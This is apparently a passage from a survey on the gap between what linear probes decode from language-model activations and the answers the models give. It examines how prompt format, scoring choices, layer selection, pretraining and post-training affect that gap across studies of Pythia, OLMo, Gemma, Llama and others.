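Examples in the prompt can also reduce accuracy. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) compared two small models on 2,365 school science questions. Llama 3.2 3B led Qwen2 1.5B by 3.8 points with no examples in the prompt and trailed it by 16.6 points with two. Llama's accuracy dropped because the examples were in the running text, and the drop disappeared when Li and Ni presented them as earlier turns of a conversation. Plain few-shot prompts, the standard way of helping a base model, can therefore lower a post-trained model's answer accuracy and make the gap between probe and answer accuracy seem to widen.

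### What the scorer accepts as an answer

Some post-trained models refuse questions that a base model would complete. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) found in *My Answer is C* that Llama 2 7B Chat refused every question in the "moral scenarios" part of MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. If the scorer marks refusals as wrong, answer accuracy on that part is zero. A probe might still do well on the same questions, and the gap between probe and answer accuracy would then reflect refusals rather than a failure to use information. Long or hedged replies have a similar effect if the scorer searches for one exact phrase.

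Alternatively, a researcher can leave such replies out. Calderon and colleagues computed accuracy only from responses that a grading model had labelled correct or incorrect, and dropped partly correct and unattempted ones, which made up less than 5%. The choice hardly matters when so few responses are dropped, but it does matter when there are many refusals, because the post-trained model's score then comes from a selected and perhaps easier set of questions. The researcher would then need to score the probe and the base model on the same set and report how many questions were excluded.

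Many studies take the model's answer to be the option letter most likely to come first in its reply, without generating the reply. Wang and colleagues checked this shortcut on six instruction-tuned models by training a classifier to identify the option chosen in each written reply. For Llama 2 7B Chat on MMLU, the two methods picked different options on 51.4% of the questions. Accuracy was 41.0% from the written replies and 34.9% from the first token, so first-token scoring alone would have added about six points to a gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy. For a Mistral 7B model, the methods disagreed on only 10.2% of questions, and accuracy differed by less than half a point.

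The difference can be much larger. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports 50.8% from written answers and 30.2% from first tokens for an instruction-tuned Gemma 7B. One cause is that the most likely first word belongs to a preamble such as "Sure". Another is that the first token may be a letter that isn't the model's answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", which the first-token method scores as option A. Both errors mostly affect models that write conversational replies, so they make post-training appear to widen the gap.

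Stricter instructions reduce the mismatch but don't remove it, and showing the model an example of the desired layout can bias its answers. When Wang and colleagues added a sample question with the answer "C", Llama 2 70B Chat's first-token answer was C on about 85% of a set of opinion questions, compared with 32% when the prompt told it to start its answer with a single letter.

First-token scores also fail on models newer than these. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models a short note about a passage and a multiple-choice question that ended with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D. The prompt then asked how many of a hundred readers with only that note would answer correctly, and allowed five replies from 10 to 90. On 118 of 120 prompts, Qwen3 4B's likeliest first token was a letter, because the model was about to answer the quoted question first.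 The five permitted numbers had a median total probability of about $10^{-15}$.

This did not show in the score, because the usual method divides each permitted answer's probability by the total for all permitted answers. If "True" has a probability of 0.0003 and "False" 0.0001, this renormalisation turns them into 75% and 25%, which looks confident. Across three Qwen3 models, the renormalised forecasts separated readers who were right from readers who were wrong with an AUC of 0.49, which is chance level. Guo and colleagues then started the model's reply with the words "Out of 100 such readers, about", so that a number had to follow, and the AUC rose to 0.62.

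A low total probability on the permitted answers calls for caution, but the score can still be informative. In another of their tests, "True" and "False" together had a median probability below one in ten million, yet the renormalised scores predicted, with an AUC of 0.86, whether a model's answers to trivia questions were correct. The total should therefore appear next to the accuracy for each checkpoint.

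Base models have the same problem when the prompt doesn't force a particular kind of reply. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, ended their prompts with the opening of a data field named "decision", and the permitted words received about 90% of the probability. With a looser ending, that share dropped below 10%. They excluded a pair of models from a task if either model's average share was under 80%. Laubrock set the limit at 30%, and two Gemma 3 base models fell below it on the negated statements, at 18% and 25%. Such a rule prevents weak base answers from being mistaken for a large gap, but it also removes the base models that post-training may have changed most.

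Many tokenizers have separate tokens for "True" with and without a space before it, and which one is more likely can depend on whether the prompt ends with a colon or with the template's line break. A script that counts only one of these tokens could favour the checkpoint that tends to use it. Laubrock added the probabilities of both.

The order of the options alone can determine a model's answer. When asked whether short chat messages were by a human or an AI, the OLMo 2 base model chose "AI" for 89% of them with one order and for none with the other. Answers that depend this heavily on order barely distinguish the texts, so their accuracy on a balanced set will be close to 50%. If the base model is more sensitive to order than the instruction-tuned model, using a single order exaggerates the base model's gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy, which makes instruction tuning appear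 to narrow the gap. Laubrock averaged the scores over both orders, which cancels a constant preference for the option in one position.

### Where the probe takes its input

Many probes take their input from the last position in the prompt. In the plain Bokaro prompt, that position is the colon after "Answer". In a chat prompt, it is part of the template, where the assistant's turn begins, and some reasoning models add an empty reasoning block before the answer. Probing the last position in both formats would therefore mean comparing different tokens at different distances from the statement.

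The direction of the resulting bias is hard to predict. The template's tokens come after the statement, so attention can gather information about the statement there, and Laubrock cites research suggesting that much of what chat training adds is concentrated at these tokens. A probe placed on them might gain accuracy and make the gap look wider. A probe placed a fixed number of tokens from the end of the prompt could instead land on one that carries little information, making the gap look narrower. Giving both models the same plain prompt aligns the positions exactly. For a comparison across formats, the last token of the statement is a useful second location because it is the same word in both.

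If a researcher tests probes at 32 layers and reports the highest test accuracy, that figure will tend to overstate the probe's true accuracy. With 32 independent estimates, all with the same true accuracy and a standard error of 2 points, the highest would be about 4 points too high on average. The errors of neighbouring layers are strongly correlated, so the real excess is smaller, but it can differ between checkpoints. It tends to be larger for a model whose probes do about equally well at many layers than for one with a single clear peak. A larger excess for the post-trained model would make the gap between probe and answer accuracy seem to widen after post-training, and a larger excess for the base model would make it seem to narrow.

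Selecting the layer on separate validation data removes this bias. Probing every model at the same fixed depth, as Laubrock does, also removes it, but could miss information that post-training moved to other layers. Reporting probe accuracy at every layer would show whether that happened.

### The Instruction Tax study

A difference in answers can remain after all attempts to match the format. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, describe their entry to a competition in which a language model of at most 32 billion parameters had to supply facts without search or fine-tuning. To choose a model, they asked models for the areas of about 100 lakes, countries and other places. They tried several wordings per question, drew 8 to 12 samples for each, and took the most frequent number as the answer, which counted as correct if it was within 5% of the true area. They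 call this procedure a "knowledge probe", but it uses only sampled answers, not activations.

Each base model received completion prompts such as "The area of X is". Its instruction-tuned version received the question through its chat interface, and then again as the same kind of completion prompt.

| Model | Base, completion | Tuned, chat | Tuned, completion | Base lead with completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
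| Gemma 3 27B | 0.880 | 0.590 | 0.580 | 30 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.720 | 0.370 | 0.320 | 40 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.640 | 8 points |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.710 | 0.630 | 0.660 | 5 points |

For Gemma 3 27B, the base model led by 29 points when each version was prompted in its usual format (completions for the base model, chat for the tuned one) and by 30 when both were given completions. Matching the prompt removed none of the difference. An unfamiliar prompt can't explain a deficit of this size, because the tuned model did about as poorly in chat, the format it was trained for.

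Khalil and Mourad repeated the test with the seating capacity of venues. Across the two relations and four pairs of models, the base model did at least as well in all eight tests. The effect varied greatly in size, even between generations of the same family. On areas, the chat-format deficit was 29 points for Gemma 3 27B and 8 for Gemma 2 27B. With 100 questions per model, the difference between two accuracies has a standard error of about 6 or 7 points if the errors are independent. The Gemma 3 deficits are much larger than that, but the deficits of 5 to 8 points in the other two models could be due to chance.

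The base version of Gemma 3 27B gave the correct area in at least one sample for 95% of the questions, but the tuned version in chat did so for only 69%. For Gemma 2 27B, the share fell only from 82% to 77%. Most of the correct answers therefore still appeared among the tuned Gemma 2 model's samples, even where its most frequent answer was wrong.

The effect was smaller on the full competition task, which had six relations, including national borders and places of death. The final system, built on the Gemma 3 27B base model, scored 0.684, against 0.568 for an elaborate chat system built on the tuned version. These systems differed in more than their weights, so Khalil and Mourad also ran the same completion system on both models in each of the four pairs. The base model's lead was 0.085 for each of the two Gemma 3 pairs, 0.016 for Mistral Nemo and zero for Gemma 2 27B.

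Khalil and Mourad never ran a base model in chat format, which limits what their study can show. They also reported each model's accuracy with its best wording, chosen on the same questions they scored, which favours models whose results vary most between wordings. They conclude that the tuned Gemma 3 had forgotten facts, but its lower accuracy could also mean that its activations still contain the areas and it no longer outputs them. Gekhman and colleagues found that a probe can rank an answer first even when it is missing from 1,000 samples, so an answer's absence from a dozen samples doesn't show that the model has forgotten it. The gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy would have widened by about 30 points if a probe performed equally well on both versions of Gemma 3 27B, and would not have changed if probe accuracy fell as much as answer accuracy.

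### Crossing checkpoint with format

The general remedy is to test both checkpoints in both formats, which gives four measurements of the gap. Let $g_{c,f}$ be the gap for checkpoint $c$ in format $f$. The comparison that most papers can make without extra work, between the base model on plain prompts and the post-trained model on chat prompts, is then the sum of two effects:

$$g_{\text{post,chat}} - g_{\text{base,plain}} = \underbrace{(g_{\text{post,plain}} - g_{\text{base,plain}})}_{\text{training, format fixed}} + \underbrace{(g_{\text{post,chat}} - g_{\text{post,plain}})}_{\text{format, weights fixed}}.$$

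The fourth measurement, the base model in chat format, gives a second estimate of the training effect, $g_{\text{post,chat}} - g_{\text{base,chat}}$. *As a Language Model* (2026) used this kind of design to study how models describe themselves, and lists several precedents.

Shapira and colleagues, for example, compared 120 pairs of models on how well they predicted people's choices in bargaining games and similar tasks. With each model in its usual format, the base model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons, a ratio of 9.7 to 1. The ratio was 5.0 to 1 when both models had plain prompts and 5.3 to 1 when both had the chat template. Using different formats exaggerated the base models' advantage, but they still had an advantage when the formats matched.

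To see how the design works for the gap between probe and answer, suppose that an invented base model on plain prompts has a gap of 20 points and its post-trained version on chat prompts has a gap of 6. The researcher now fills in the two missing combinations and adds a third prompt, with eight solved examples in plain text:

| Prompt | Base: probe / answers | Base gap | Post-trained: probe / answers | Post-trained gap | Change |
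|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no examples | 85% / 65% | 20 | 85% / 70% | 15 | −5 |
| Chat template, no examples | 83% / 55% | 28 | 86% / 80% | 6 | −22 |
| Plain, eight examples | 85% / 76% | 9 | 86% / 78% | 8 | −1 |

In the original comparison, the gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy narrowed by 14 points. On plain prompts without examples, it narrows by only 5 points, and the other 9 come from giving the post-trained model its template. Much of the −22 change in the second row comes from the base model answering poorly in a format it had never learned. With eight examples, the gaps are nearly equal. In this case, the base model could already use most of the information the probe found once the prompt made the task clear, and post-training mainly taught the model to recognise the task without examples.

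However, examples may teach the model more than just the layout. In Laubrock's study, 16 labelled texts often improved judgements of authorship in both base and post-trained models by indicating which features of a text went with which label. If examples close the gap between probe and answer accuracy, the gap could therefore have come from an unclear prompt or from a wrong rule that the examples corrected. A probe also learns from labelled data, so giving the model labelled examples makes the comparison fairer, but the comparison then measures what the model can answer after seeing examples rather than what it answers unaided.

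Each prompt needs several paraphrases because a single wording can produce an effect of its own. When Laubrock moved the authorship question from after the text to before it, the estimated effect of post-training on $d'$ changed by 0.30 on average for a given model and set of texts. The average magnitude of the effect was 0.43. Li and Ni found that one combination of wording and option order is also a poor guide to how difficult individual questions are. They recommend averaging over wordings and option orders, which are interchangeable, but reporting results with and without examples separately because those are different tests.

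Even an identical prompt favors one of the models, because the base model is more used to plain text and the post-trained model to its chat template. How much this matters depends on the task. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) had 41 models complete stories about where a character would look for an object that someone had moved. Concerned that completions were unfair to the instruction-tuned models, they also gave 21 of those models the same stories as questions in their chat templates. Average accuracy rose only from 59.4% to 62%, and the best models did not improve.

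In other cases, the choice of format affects the size of a difference but not its direction. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) measured how well Qwen 2.5 models agreed with a reference ranking of answers. At every size, the instruction-tuned version agreed more closely than the base model on plain prompts and with the template, although the template made some margins much larger.

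If the gap changes in the same direction in both formats, neither model's unfamiliarity with one format is likely to explain the change. If the gap changes in different directions, post-training has had different effects in the two formats, and an average would not describe either effect. Li and Ni found 16 pairs of models whose order reversed between prompts with and without examples. In 15 of these pairs, averaging the two results still ranked one model above the other.

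## Gaps in models that have only been pretrained

Prompt format matters less when the task is to continue a sentence, which is all a base model has learned to do. Studies that follow one model through pretraining mostly use such tasks. These studies can show whether a gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy exists before any assistant training, and whether more pretraining closes it.

Most of the evidence comes from the Pythia models, released by the research group EleutherAI. Each has 154 public checkpoints, from the random weights at step 0 to the end of training at step 143,000. Their training text, the Pile, dates from 2020, before today's chat assistants, so it is very unlikely to have taught the models to behave like one.

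### Grammar and number comparisons

*Learning to Read Out* (October 2026) tested Pythia 1B and 6.9B on prompts with two candidate next words, only one of them correct. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, "are" is correct and "is" is wrong. Answer accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model gives the correct word the higher score, so chance is 50%. The probe takes the activation after the last layer, just before the model multiplies it by the output matrix $W_U$, and predicts the property that decides the answer. Here, that property is whether the subject is singular or plural.

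On simple agreement of this kind, a large gap opened and closed very early. At step 512 of Pythia 6.9B's training, the probe scored 93% and the model's answers 50%. By step 2,000, about 1.4% of the way through training, both had reached 100%. Other gaps were still there at the end. The study covered 20 task families at 24 checkpoints, and these are the final results for the eight in its main comparison:

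| Task (Pythia 6.9B) | Probe at step 0 | Final probe | Final answers | Final gap, in points | Final gap in Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 60% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Agreement across a phrase ("The judge by the street") | 43% | 100% | 97% | 3 | 3 |
| Subject relative clause ("The author that admires the senators") | 73% | 100% | 75% | 25 | 21 |
| Object relative clause ("The author that the senators admire") | 73% | 100% | 91% | 10 | 13 |
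| Which of two people receives an object | 92% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Which number is greater | 86% | 100% | 63% | 37 | 55 |
| Which number is smaller | 86% | 100% | 45% | 55 | 40 |
| "84 is greater than 64": true or false | 89% | 99% | 51% | 48 | 48 |

The largest gaps are on number comparisons, but the probe already scored 86% to 89% on these when the model's weights were random. A random network still gives each number a distinct activation, and the same numbers appear in both the training and test pairs. The probe can therefore learn that 95 is usually the larger number in a pair and 7 the smaller. Pythia answers these questions badly, but the gaps do not show that it computes the comparison and then fails to use the result.

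Probes trained on shuffled labels scored below 56% on all eight tasks, which rules out pure memorisation. Shuffling also breaks the link between a number's size and its label, so that control could not have revealed the shortcut with numbers, but the probe at step 0 does. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) used the same check when it probed eight pretrained models for two properties of geometric constraints. On one property, the probes' macro-F1, which averages performance over the classes, was almost as high on random weights (0.68 to 0.69) as on the pretrained models (0.72 to 0.74). On the other, pretraining raised it by 0.17 to 0.22.

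The subject relative clauses in Pythia 1B are the clearest example of a lasting gap. After "The author that admires the senators", the model must rank "likes" above "like". The probe scored 56% at step 0, close to chance, and 100% by step 512, so the model acquired this information during training. Answer accuracy was 22% at step 512, 55% at step 2,000 and 79% at the end, leaving a gap of 21 points.

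Even this gap concerns only which of two words the model rates as more likely. In the final Pythia 6.9B, the correct verb was never the most likely token in the whole vocabulary after a subject relative clause, so a user who let the model continue the sentence would usually have seen a different word.

### Whether the output matrix lags behind

The output matrix is itself a product of training, so early answers may be poor because $W_U$ has not caught up with the activations. If $x$ is the final activation and $w_t$ the column of $W_U$ for token $t$, the token's score changes between two checkpoints by

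$$\Delta z_t = \Delta x \cdot w_t + x \cdot \Delta w_t + \Delta x \cdot \Delta w_t.$$

A better answer can therefore come from a change in the activation, the matrix, or both. To separate these causes, *Learning to Read Out* multiplied the activations from one checkpoint by the matrix from another. On simple agreement, Pythia 1B's activations at step 1,000 gave 80.0% accuracy with their own matrix and 92.5% with the final one. Rotating the final matrix to match the earlier one as closely as possible reduced accuracy to 56.6%. The gain depends on how the two matrices' coordinates line up, so it is weak evidence of a lag.

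A training experiment gives firmer evidence because the researchers directly varied the learning rate of $W_U$. They trained three models of 31 million parameters that differed only in this rate, and used a probe to predict how common the next token would be. Lower rates produced a larger early gap between probe and model. The gap closed by step 1,024 at the normal rate and at four times that rate, and by step 2,048 at a quarter of the normal rate. Final losses were almost the same. However, there was only one run per learning rate, and the models were tiny.

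Slow learning in the output matrix does not account for the gaps that last, however. When applied to the final activations of Pythia 6.9B, the best output matrix from any other intermediate checkpoint left 85% of the gap on subject relative clauses and 47% to 70% of the gaps on numbers. *Learning to Read Out* does not explain why further training did not bring the scores for these words into line with what the probe can extract.

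### Recalling pairs from the prompt

Ravulapalli and Chadha's word-pair prompts match names with one-word tasks at random, so the model can find the answer only in the prompt.

For Pythia 1.4B, they sorted the errors in 400 trials by whether the probe was right and whether the model gave the correct task a probability of at least one in six, the guessing rate for six pairs:

| Trials the model got wrong | Step 1,000 | Step 143,000 |
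|---|---|---|
| All errors | 330 | 272 |
| Probe right, correct task at or above 1/6 | 11 | 78 |
| Probe right, correct task below 1/6 | 64 | 147 |
| Probe wrong, correct task at or above 1/6 | 34 | 7 |
| Probe wrong, correct task below 1/6 | 221 | 40 |

The probe was right on 23% of the model's errors at step 1,000 and on 83% at step 143,000. Looking only at errors exaggerates the gap between probe and model accuracy, but the counts also set limits on the gap over all 400 trials. At step 143,000, the model was right on 128 trials (32%). The probe was right on at least 225 (56%), even if it failed on every trial the model got right, so the gap was at least 24 points. By the same reasoning, the gap at step 1,000 was between 1 and 19 points, so it grew during pretraining.

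Ravulapalli and Chadha chose the probe's layer separately at each checkpoint, which makes the two columns less comparable. Their second implementation, which shares no analysis code with the first, keeps the layer fixed. There, probe accuracy rose from 26% to 97% over pretraining while answer accuracy reached 61%, a final gap of 36 points. The gap widened by about 18 points for every tenfold increase in training, with an interval from 13 to 28. Pythia 410M showed no detectable widening, and its probes stayed near the guessing rate.

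Probe accuracy depends heavily on which layer the probe reads. On the last layer of Pythia 1.4B, it was about 38%, roughly 32 points below the best layer. The wide gaps come from earlier layers, which means much of what the probe finds there has become hard for a linear probe to extract by the time the model computes its scores.

They compared classifiers on the final activation and on the scores and found no clear difference, either on the late errors or over all 250 test trials. Over all trials, the activation had a small advantage in log loss of 0.096, but the interval, −0.051 to 0.238, includes zero. At step 1,000, the scores did much better on the errors, by 1.81, but both classifiers identified fewer than one answer in twenty.

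The scores moved towards the right answer during training. The correct task ranked second on 5% of the errors at step 1,000 and on 22% at step 143,000. As the counterexample with two scores showed, a model's top choice can be wrong even when its scores fully identify the answer. These results therefore establish a gap between what a probe can extract and what the model chooses, but they do not show that the model's last step discards information.

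### Steering towards the probe's answer

If a probe finds the right answer, adding that answer's direction to the activations might correct the model. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested this by taking the direction that leads from the model's chosen task to the task the probe predicts. They added a vector in that direction, half as long as the activation itself, and ran the remaining layers again. For comparison, they also steered towards the correct task, using the labels, and in a random direction. The percentages are the shares of Pythia 1.4B's errors that each intervention corrected:

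| Step | Errors | Towards the correct task | Towards the probe's task | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| 8,000 | 298 | 80% | 19% | 4% |
| 143,000 | 271 | 89% | 64% | 8% |

At the end of training, steering towards the probe's task corrected eight times as many errors as a random push of the same size. Accuracy over all trials rose from 32% to 75%, so steering did little damage to correct answers. At step 8,000, accuracy over all trials fell slightly, from 25.5% to 23.8%. The result at the end of training shows that the later layers respond specifically to the probe's direction, so that direction is more than an irrelevant correlate.

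A network can respond to a strong artificial push along a direction that plays little part in its ordinary computation. Successful steering therefore does not show that the unmodified model uses the direction when it answers, or identify the step where the model's own answer went wrong.

The rise from 1% to 64% also does not show that the model became easier to steer. By step 8,000, steering towards the correct task already corrected 80% of errors, 61 points more than steering towards the task the probe predicted. The two interventions are identical whenever the probe is right, so the probe must have predicted a wrong task on at least 61% of those errors. Better probe predictions could therefore explain much of the improvement after step 8,000.

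### A gap that mostly closes in OLMo 3

Pythia dates from 2023, and newer base models may behave differently. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 3 32B throughout pretraining, using a more artificial task. The researchers give the model nine numbered sentences and add a vector to its activations at one of them. They then ask the model which sentence it was. Chance accuracy is 11.1%.

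When the model had been trained on 8.4 billion tokens, a probe identified the altered sentence with 98.3% accuracy, while the model's answers were at chance. In the released base model, the probe's accuracy was 99.1% and the answers' accuracy was 89.6%, so the gap shrank from 87 points to less than 10 without any assistant training. The released model had also been through mid-training and further training on long texts, and the comparison does not show how much each stage contributed.

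The size of the final gap depends on the test setup. For these results, Rubin and colleagues added the vector at the first layer, partly because the released model answered best with that setting. When they added it at layer 6 instead, answer accuracy was only 37.7%. At step 0 the probe already scored 37.2%, compared with 11.3% for shuffled labels, because even a random network carries traces of such a large disturbance to later positions. The probe also learned from 288 labelled trials, while the model had no examples in its prompt.

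### Perplexity and expressed doubt in classical Chinese

Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, compared a model's token probabilities with the doubt it puts into words. They trained a model of 318 million parameters from scratch on 1.56 billion tokens of classical Chinese, with no assistant training. Their internal measure was perplexity, which is low when the model finds a text predictable:

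$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t})\Big).$$

Prompts about 92 real historical events had an average perplexity of 31.3. The average was 74.7 for 92 invented events, or 2.39 times as high. It was highest, at 132.8, for prompts that added an invented detail to a real event. One such prompt described the poet Su Shi passing the imperial examination and presenting the art of flying.

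The model's written replies did not reflect this difference. Phrases such as "not known" appeared in 3.5% of replies to unfamiliar questions and 8.3% of replies to familiar ones. Chen and colleagues attribute the reversal to a convention of courtly modesty in which officials in the training texts often write "this foolish minister does not know" before giving a detailed answer. They call the reversal only suggestive because the statistical test treats seven checkpoints of one training run as independent. They also tested four English GPT-2 models and three Japanese ones. Perplexity separated real from invented events in all but the two smallest Japanese models, but none of these seven models expressed significantly more doubt on unfamiliar questions.

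This gap differs from the one between probe and answer because Chen and colleagues trained no probe. They measured perplexity, which comes from the model's output probabilities, and Gekhman and colleagues would class those as external. The result shows that a model's probabilities can carry information about what is real even when its wording does not. Part of the difference in perplexity may come from odd phrasing, since "the art of flying" would be improbable after almost any name. Chen and colleagues conclude that expressing doubt requires explicit training such as RLHF, but they did not post-train their model to test this.

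### Base models and world facts

Relative clauses, lists of pairs and disturbed activations are far from the question whether Bokaro is in India, which depends on facts stored during training. An older study did compare probes and answers on such facts in base models. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on general yes/no questions (BoolQ), science questions with two options (SciQ) and true or false claims about the world (CREAK):

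| Dataset | GPT-2 XL: probe / answers | Gap, in points | GPT-J: probe / answers | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 62.9% / 61.8% | 1.1 | 62.5% / 61.8% | 0.7 |
| SciQ | 78.8% / 76.1% | 2.7 | 88.6% / 84.1% | 4.5 |
| CREAK | 63.5% / 51.1% | 12.4 | 71.0% / 50.4% | 20.6 |

The probes were more accurate than the models' answers in every comparison, but the gap was large only on CREAK, where the answers were almost at chance. A strong bias towards "true" or "false" could produce that result on its own. Liu and colleagues used a single prompt template for each experiment and thought better prompts would probably change the results, especially on CREAK. On BoolQ and SciQ, the answer was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Liu and colleagues attributed much of the probes' advantage to better calibration on uncertain items.

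They also trained GPT-2 XL itself on correct question-answer pairs. Its answers were then more accurate than the probe on the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but less accurate by 1.7 on BoolQ. Some of the original gap may therefore have arisen because only the probe had been trained on labelled examples.

The timing of the grammar results may not apply to facts either. The probe for subject number was near its ceiling within the first half percent of training, whereas *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) found that a representation of truth that doesn't depend on particular words forms more slowly. A gap on facts could therefore open later and have less time to close.

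Pretraining alone can thus leave a gap of more than 20 points between probe and answer accuracy on particular tasks, so assistant training is not needed to explain every such gap. The evidence for world facts is much weaker because it comes from two old models, with one prompt per experiment, and shows a large difference on only one dataset. To find out whether a current base model already misjudges statements like the one about Bokaro when its probe gets them right, researchers would need to measure both accuracies on the same factual statements in the base model and its post-trained version.

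## What paired comparisons have found

Laubrock made this measurement on six families of open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Several base models misjudged negated statements, like the one about Bokaro, that a probe classified correctly, and post-training mostly corrected their answers. In the same study, post-training made answers worse on average when the task was to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. Whether post-training improves answers therefore seems to depend on the task, and older comparisons of base and instruction-tuned models had similarly mixed results.

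### The first pairs of base and instruct models

An early sign that instruction tuning can leave a gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy came from Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), a 2023 method. ITI uses probes to find directions in the activations that go with truthful answers, then shifts the activations along those directions while the model writes. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) summarises the original result on the misconceptions benchmark TruthfulQA, where ITI raised the score of Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA 7B, by 32.6 points from 32.5%. The LLaMA 7B base model scores about 25%, so ITI added far more than the tuning had. This evidence is indirect because a gain from steering does not measure probe accuracy.

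Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and on an instruct version of each. The models answered questions from ten datasets in free text, and a probe predicted whether each answer was right. The probes usually worked best on the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. At the last of these tokens, the probe's AUC was higher for the instruct model on nine of the ten datasets for Mistral and on six of ten for Llama. The average rise was 0.04 for Mistral and 0.02 for Llama. Because the probes predicted correctness, their labels changed along with the models' answers, so such small rises are weak evidence that the activations changed.

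A model's output probabilities also predict its errors, and tuning made a larger difference to how they compared with the probe. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the lowest probability of any token in the answer predicted the Mistral base model's errors as well as the probe did, with AUCs of 0.85 and 0.84. For the instruct version, the probe reached 0.85 and the best output-based measure only 0.75. For Llama, both methods scored 0.82 on the base model, but on the instruct version the probe scored 0.83 and the output-based measure 0.79. Tuning also increased the probe's advantage for both Mistral and Llama on the other two datasets that test factual recall without a supporting text. On mathematics, the advantage grew for Mistral and shrank for Llama.

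Orgad and colleagues then used the probe to choose answers. They sampled 30 answers per question, took the one the probe rated most likely to be correct, and compared its accuracy with that of the greedy answer, which the model produces by taking the most likely token at every step. They tested this on trivia, mathematics problems and WinoBias, where the model has to work out which of two people a pronoun refers to, sometimes against a gender stereotype. The table also shows the probe's lead over a majority vote, which takes the most frequent of the 30 answers.

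| Model and task | Base: greedy / probe's choice | Instruct: greedy / probe's choice | Lead over greedy, in points | Lead over majority vote, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, trivia | 63% / 62% | 63% / 71% | −1 → +8 | −3 → +4 |
| Mistral, mathematics | 25% / 60% | 55% / 70% | +35 → +15 | +11 → +13 |
| Mistral, WinoBias | 69% / 83% | 77% / 79% | +14 → +2 | +21 → +2 |
| Llama, trivia | 66% / 68% | 69% / 73% | +2 → +4 | 0 → +2 |
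| Llama, mathematics | 30% / 70% | 89% / 91% | +40 → +2 | +8 → 0 |
| Llama, WinoBias | 73% / 84% | 75% / 83% | +11 → +8 | +18 → +7 |

The gap between probe accuracy and greedy answer accuracy on mathematics narrowed sharply from the base models to the instruction-tuned ones, largely because the base models' greedy answers were unusually poor. A majority vote alone raised the Mistral base model's accuracy from 25% to 49% and the Llama base model's from 30% to 62%. Mistral's gap did not narrow when probe accuracy was compared with majority-vote accuracy instead.

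The widening on trivia is just as doubtful. A random sample from either base model was 8 or 9 points less accurate than its greedy answer, so the probe had worse answers to choose from. The probe's choice was more accurate than a random sample by 8 points before tuning and 7 after for Mistral, and by 10 and 6 for Llama. Only the narrowing on WinoBias holds for both models against greedy answers, majority votes and random samples. But Orgad and colleagues prompted the base and instruct models differently, so part of that change could come from the prompt format.

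ITI seems to help newer instruction-tuned models less. Sun tested it on Llama 3 8B Instruct with 100 TruthfulQA questions, counting answers as good only if they were both truthful and informative. Greedy decoding scored 59%, and ITI scored 56% at its best setting. Sun lists the difference as 2 points, although the two scores differ by 3. Sun calculated that a separate run on all 817 questions, which did not include ITI, could reliably detect only effects of about 4.8 points or more. That implies a threshold of roughly 14 points for 100 questions, so this result can't rule out a modest benefit, but a gain as large as Alpaca's would have been obvious.

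Sun suggests that alignment training has already captured most of what steering methods used to add. However, Llama 3 8B is a different and much newer model than Alpaca, so the comparison between them is not matched. The failure of steering also doesn't show that probe and answer now agree. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, Park and colleagues' knowledge probe still beat Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by a wide margin. Scores for free-text answers also depend heavily on the judge. One learned method that Sun tested appeared to gain 1 point with one judge model, lose 3 when that judge's instructions changed, and lose 21 with a different judge.

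### Negated statements: post-training repairs the answers

Laubrock avoided most of these problems by giving the base and post-trained models the same plain prompt and the same fixed statements. One pair in the negated set is "The city of Bokaro is not in China", which is true, and "The city of Bokaro is not in India", which is false. Laubrock scored both the answers and the probes by $d'$, and the highest possible score with this method and 748 pairs is 4.54.

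| Model | Answers, base | Answers after SFT | Answers, final | Probe, base → final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 | 4.54 → 4.54 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 → 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | not released | 3.46 | 4.54 → 4.34 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | not released | 4.54 | 4.54 → 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | not released | 4.54 | 4.54 → 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 | 4.54 → 4.31 |

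The probe separated true from false statements perfectly or almost perfectly in every model. The OLMo 2 base model's answers barely separated them (AUC 0.71), and the Apertus base model's answers showed more support for "True" on false statements than on true ones (AUC 0.27). SFT raised both AUCs to at least 0.99, and the later training stages changed them little.

Both of these base models also answered "False" to almost every statement, so they would have given the same answer about Bokaro whichever country the statement named. That bias alone would have produced a gap in accuracy, but it can't explain the low values of $d'$, which don't depend on the threshold.

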